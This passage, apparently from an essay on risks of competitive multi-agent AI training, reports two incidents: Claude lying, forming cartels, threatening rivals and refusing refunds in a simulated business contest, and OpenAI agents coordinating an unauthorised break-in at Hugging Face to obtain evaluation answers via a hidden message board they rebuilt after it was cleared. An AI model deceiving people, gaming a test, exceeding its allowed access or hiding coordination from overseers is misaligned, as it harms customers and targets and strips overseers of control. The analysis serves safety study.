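There is some evidence of harmful side effects. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) trained agents to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training. The behaviour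 disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Claude Opus 4.8.

The members of a cartel cooperate with each other, but their customers face higher prices. The case also shows how training for a sensible purpose can make a model treat people worse, even if it started with human norms. Anthropic could correct the problem because it noticed the behaviour and knew what training to change. In a long co-evolution run, the cause might be thousands of generations of competition, and removing it could mean starting again.

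### An attack by coordinating agents

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. Anderson reports that the agents, which were supposed to work independently, set up a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part.

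The incident shows that agents built on human text can cooperate well with each other without serving people. It doesn't test the argument about agents bred to very high fitness, because nobody has shown that co-evolution produced these agents. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. When Anderson wrote in August, outside investigations were still under way and it was unclear how much safety training the models had received.

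OpenAI believes that one cause of the harmful teamwork was training agents to do useful work as subordinates of a coordinating agent, which made them more willing to defer to other agents. OpenAI also cleared the message board once without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson expects that repeatedly breaking up such groups would select for the most persistent and secretive ones, even if nobody intended this.
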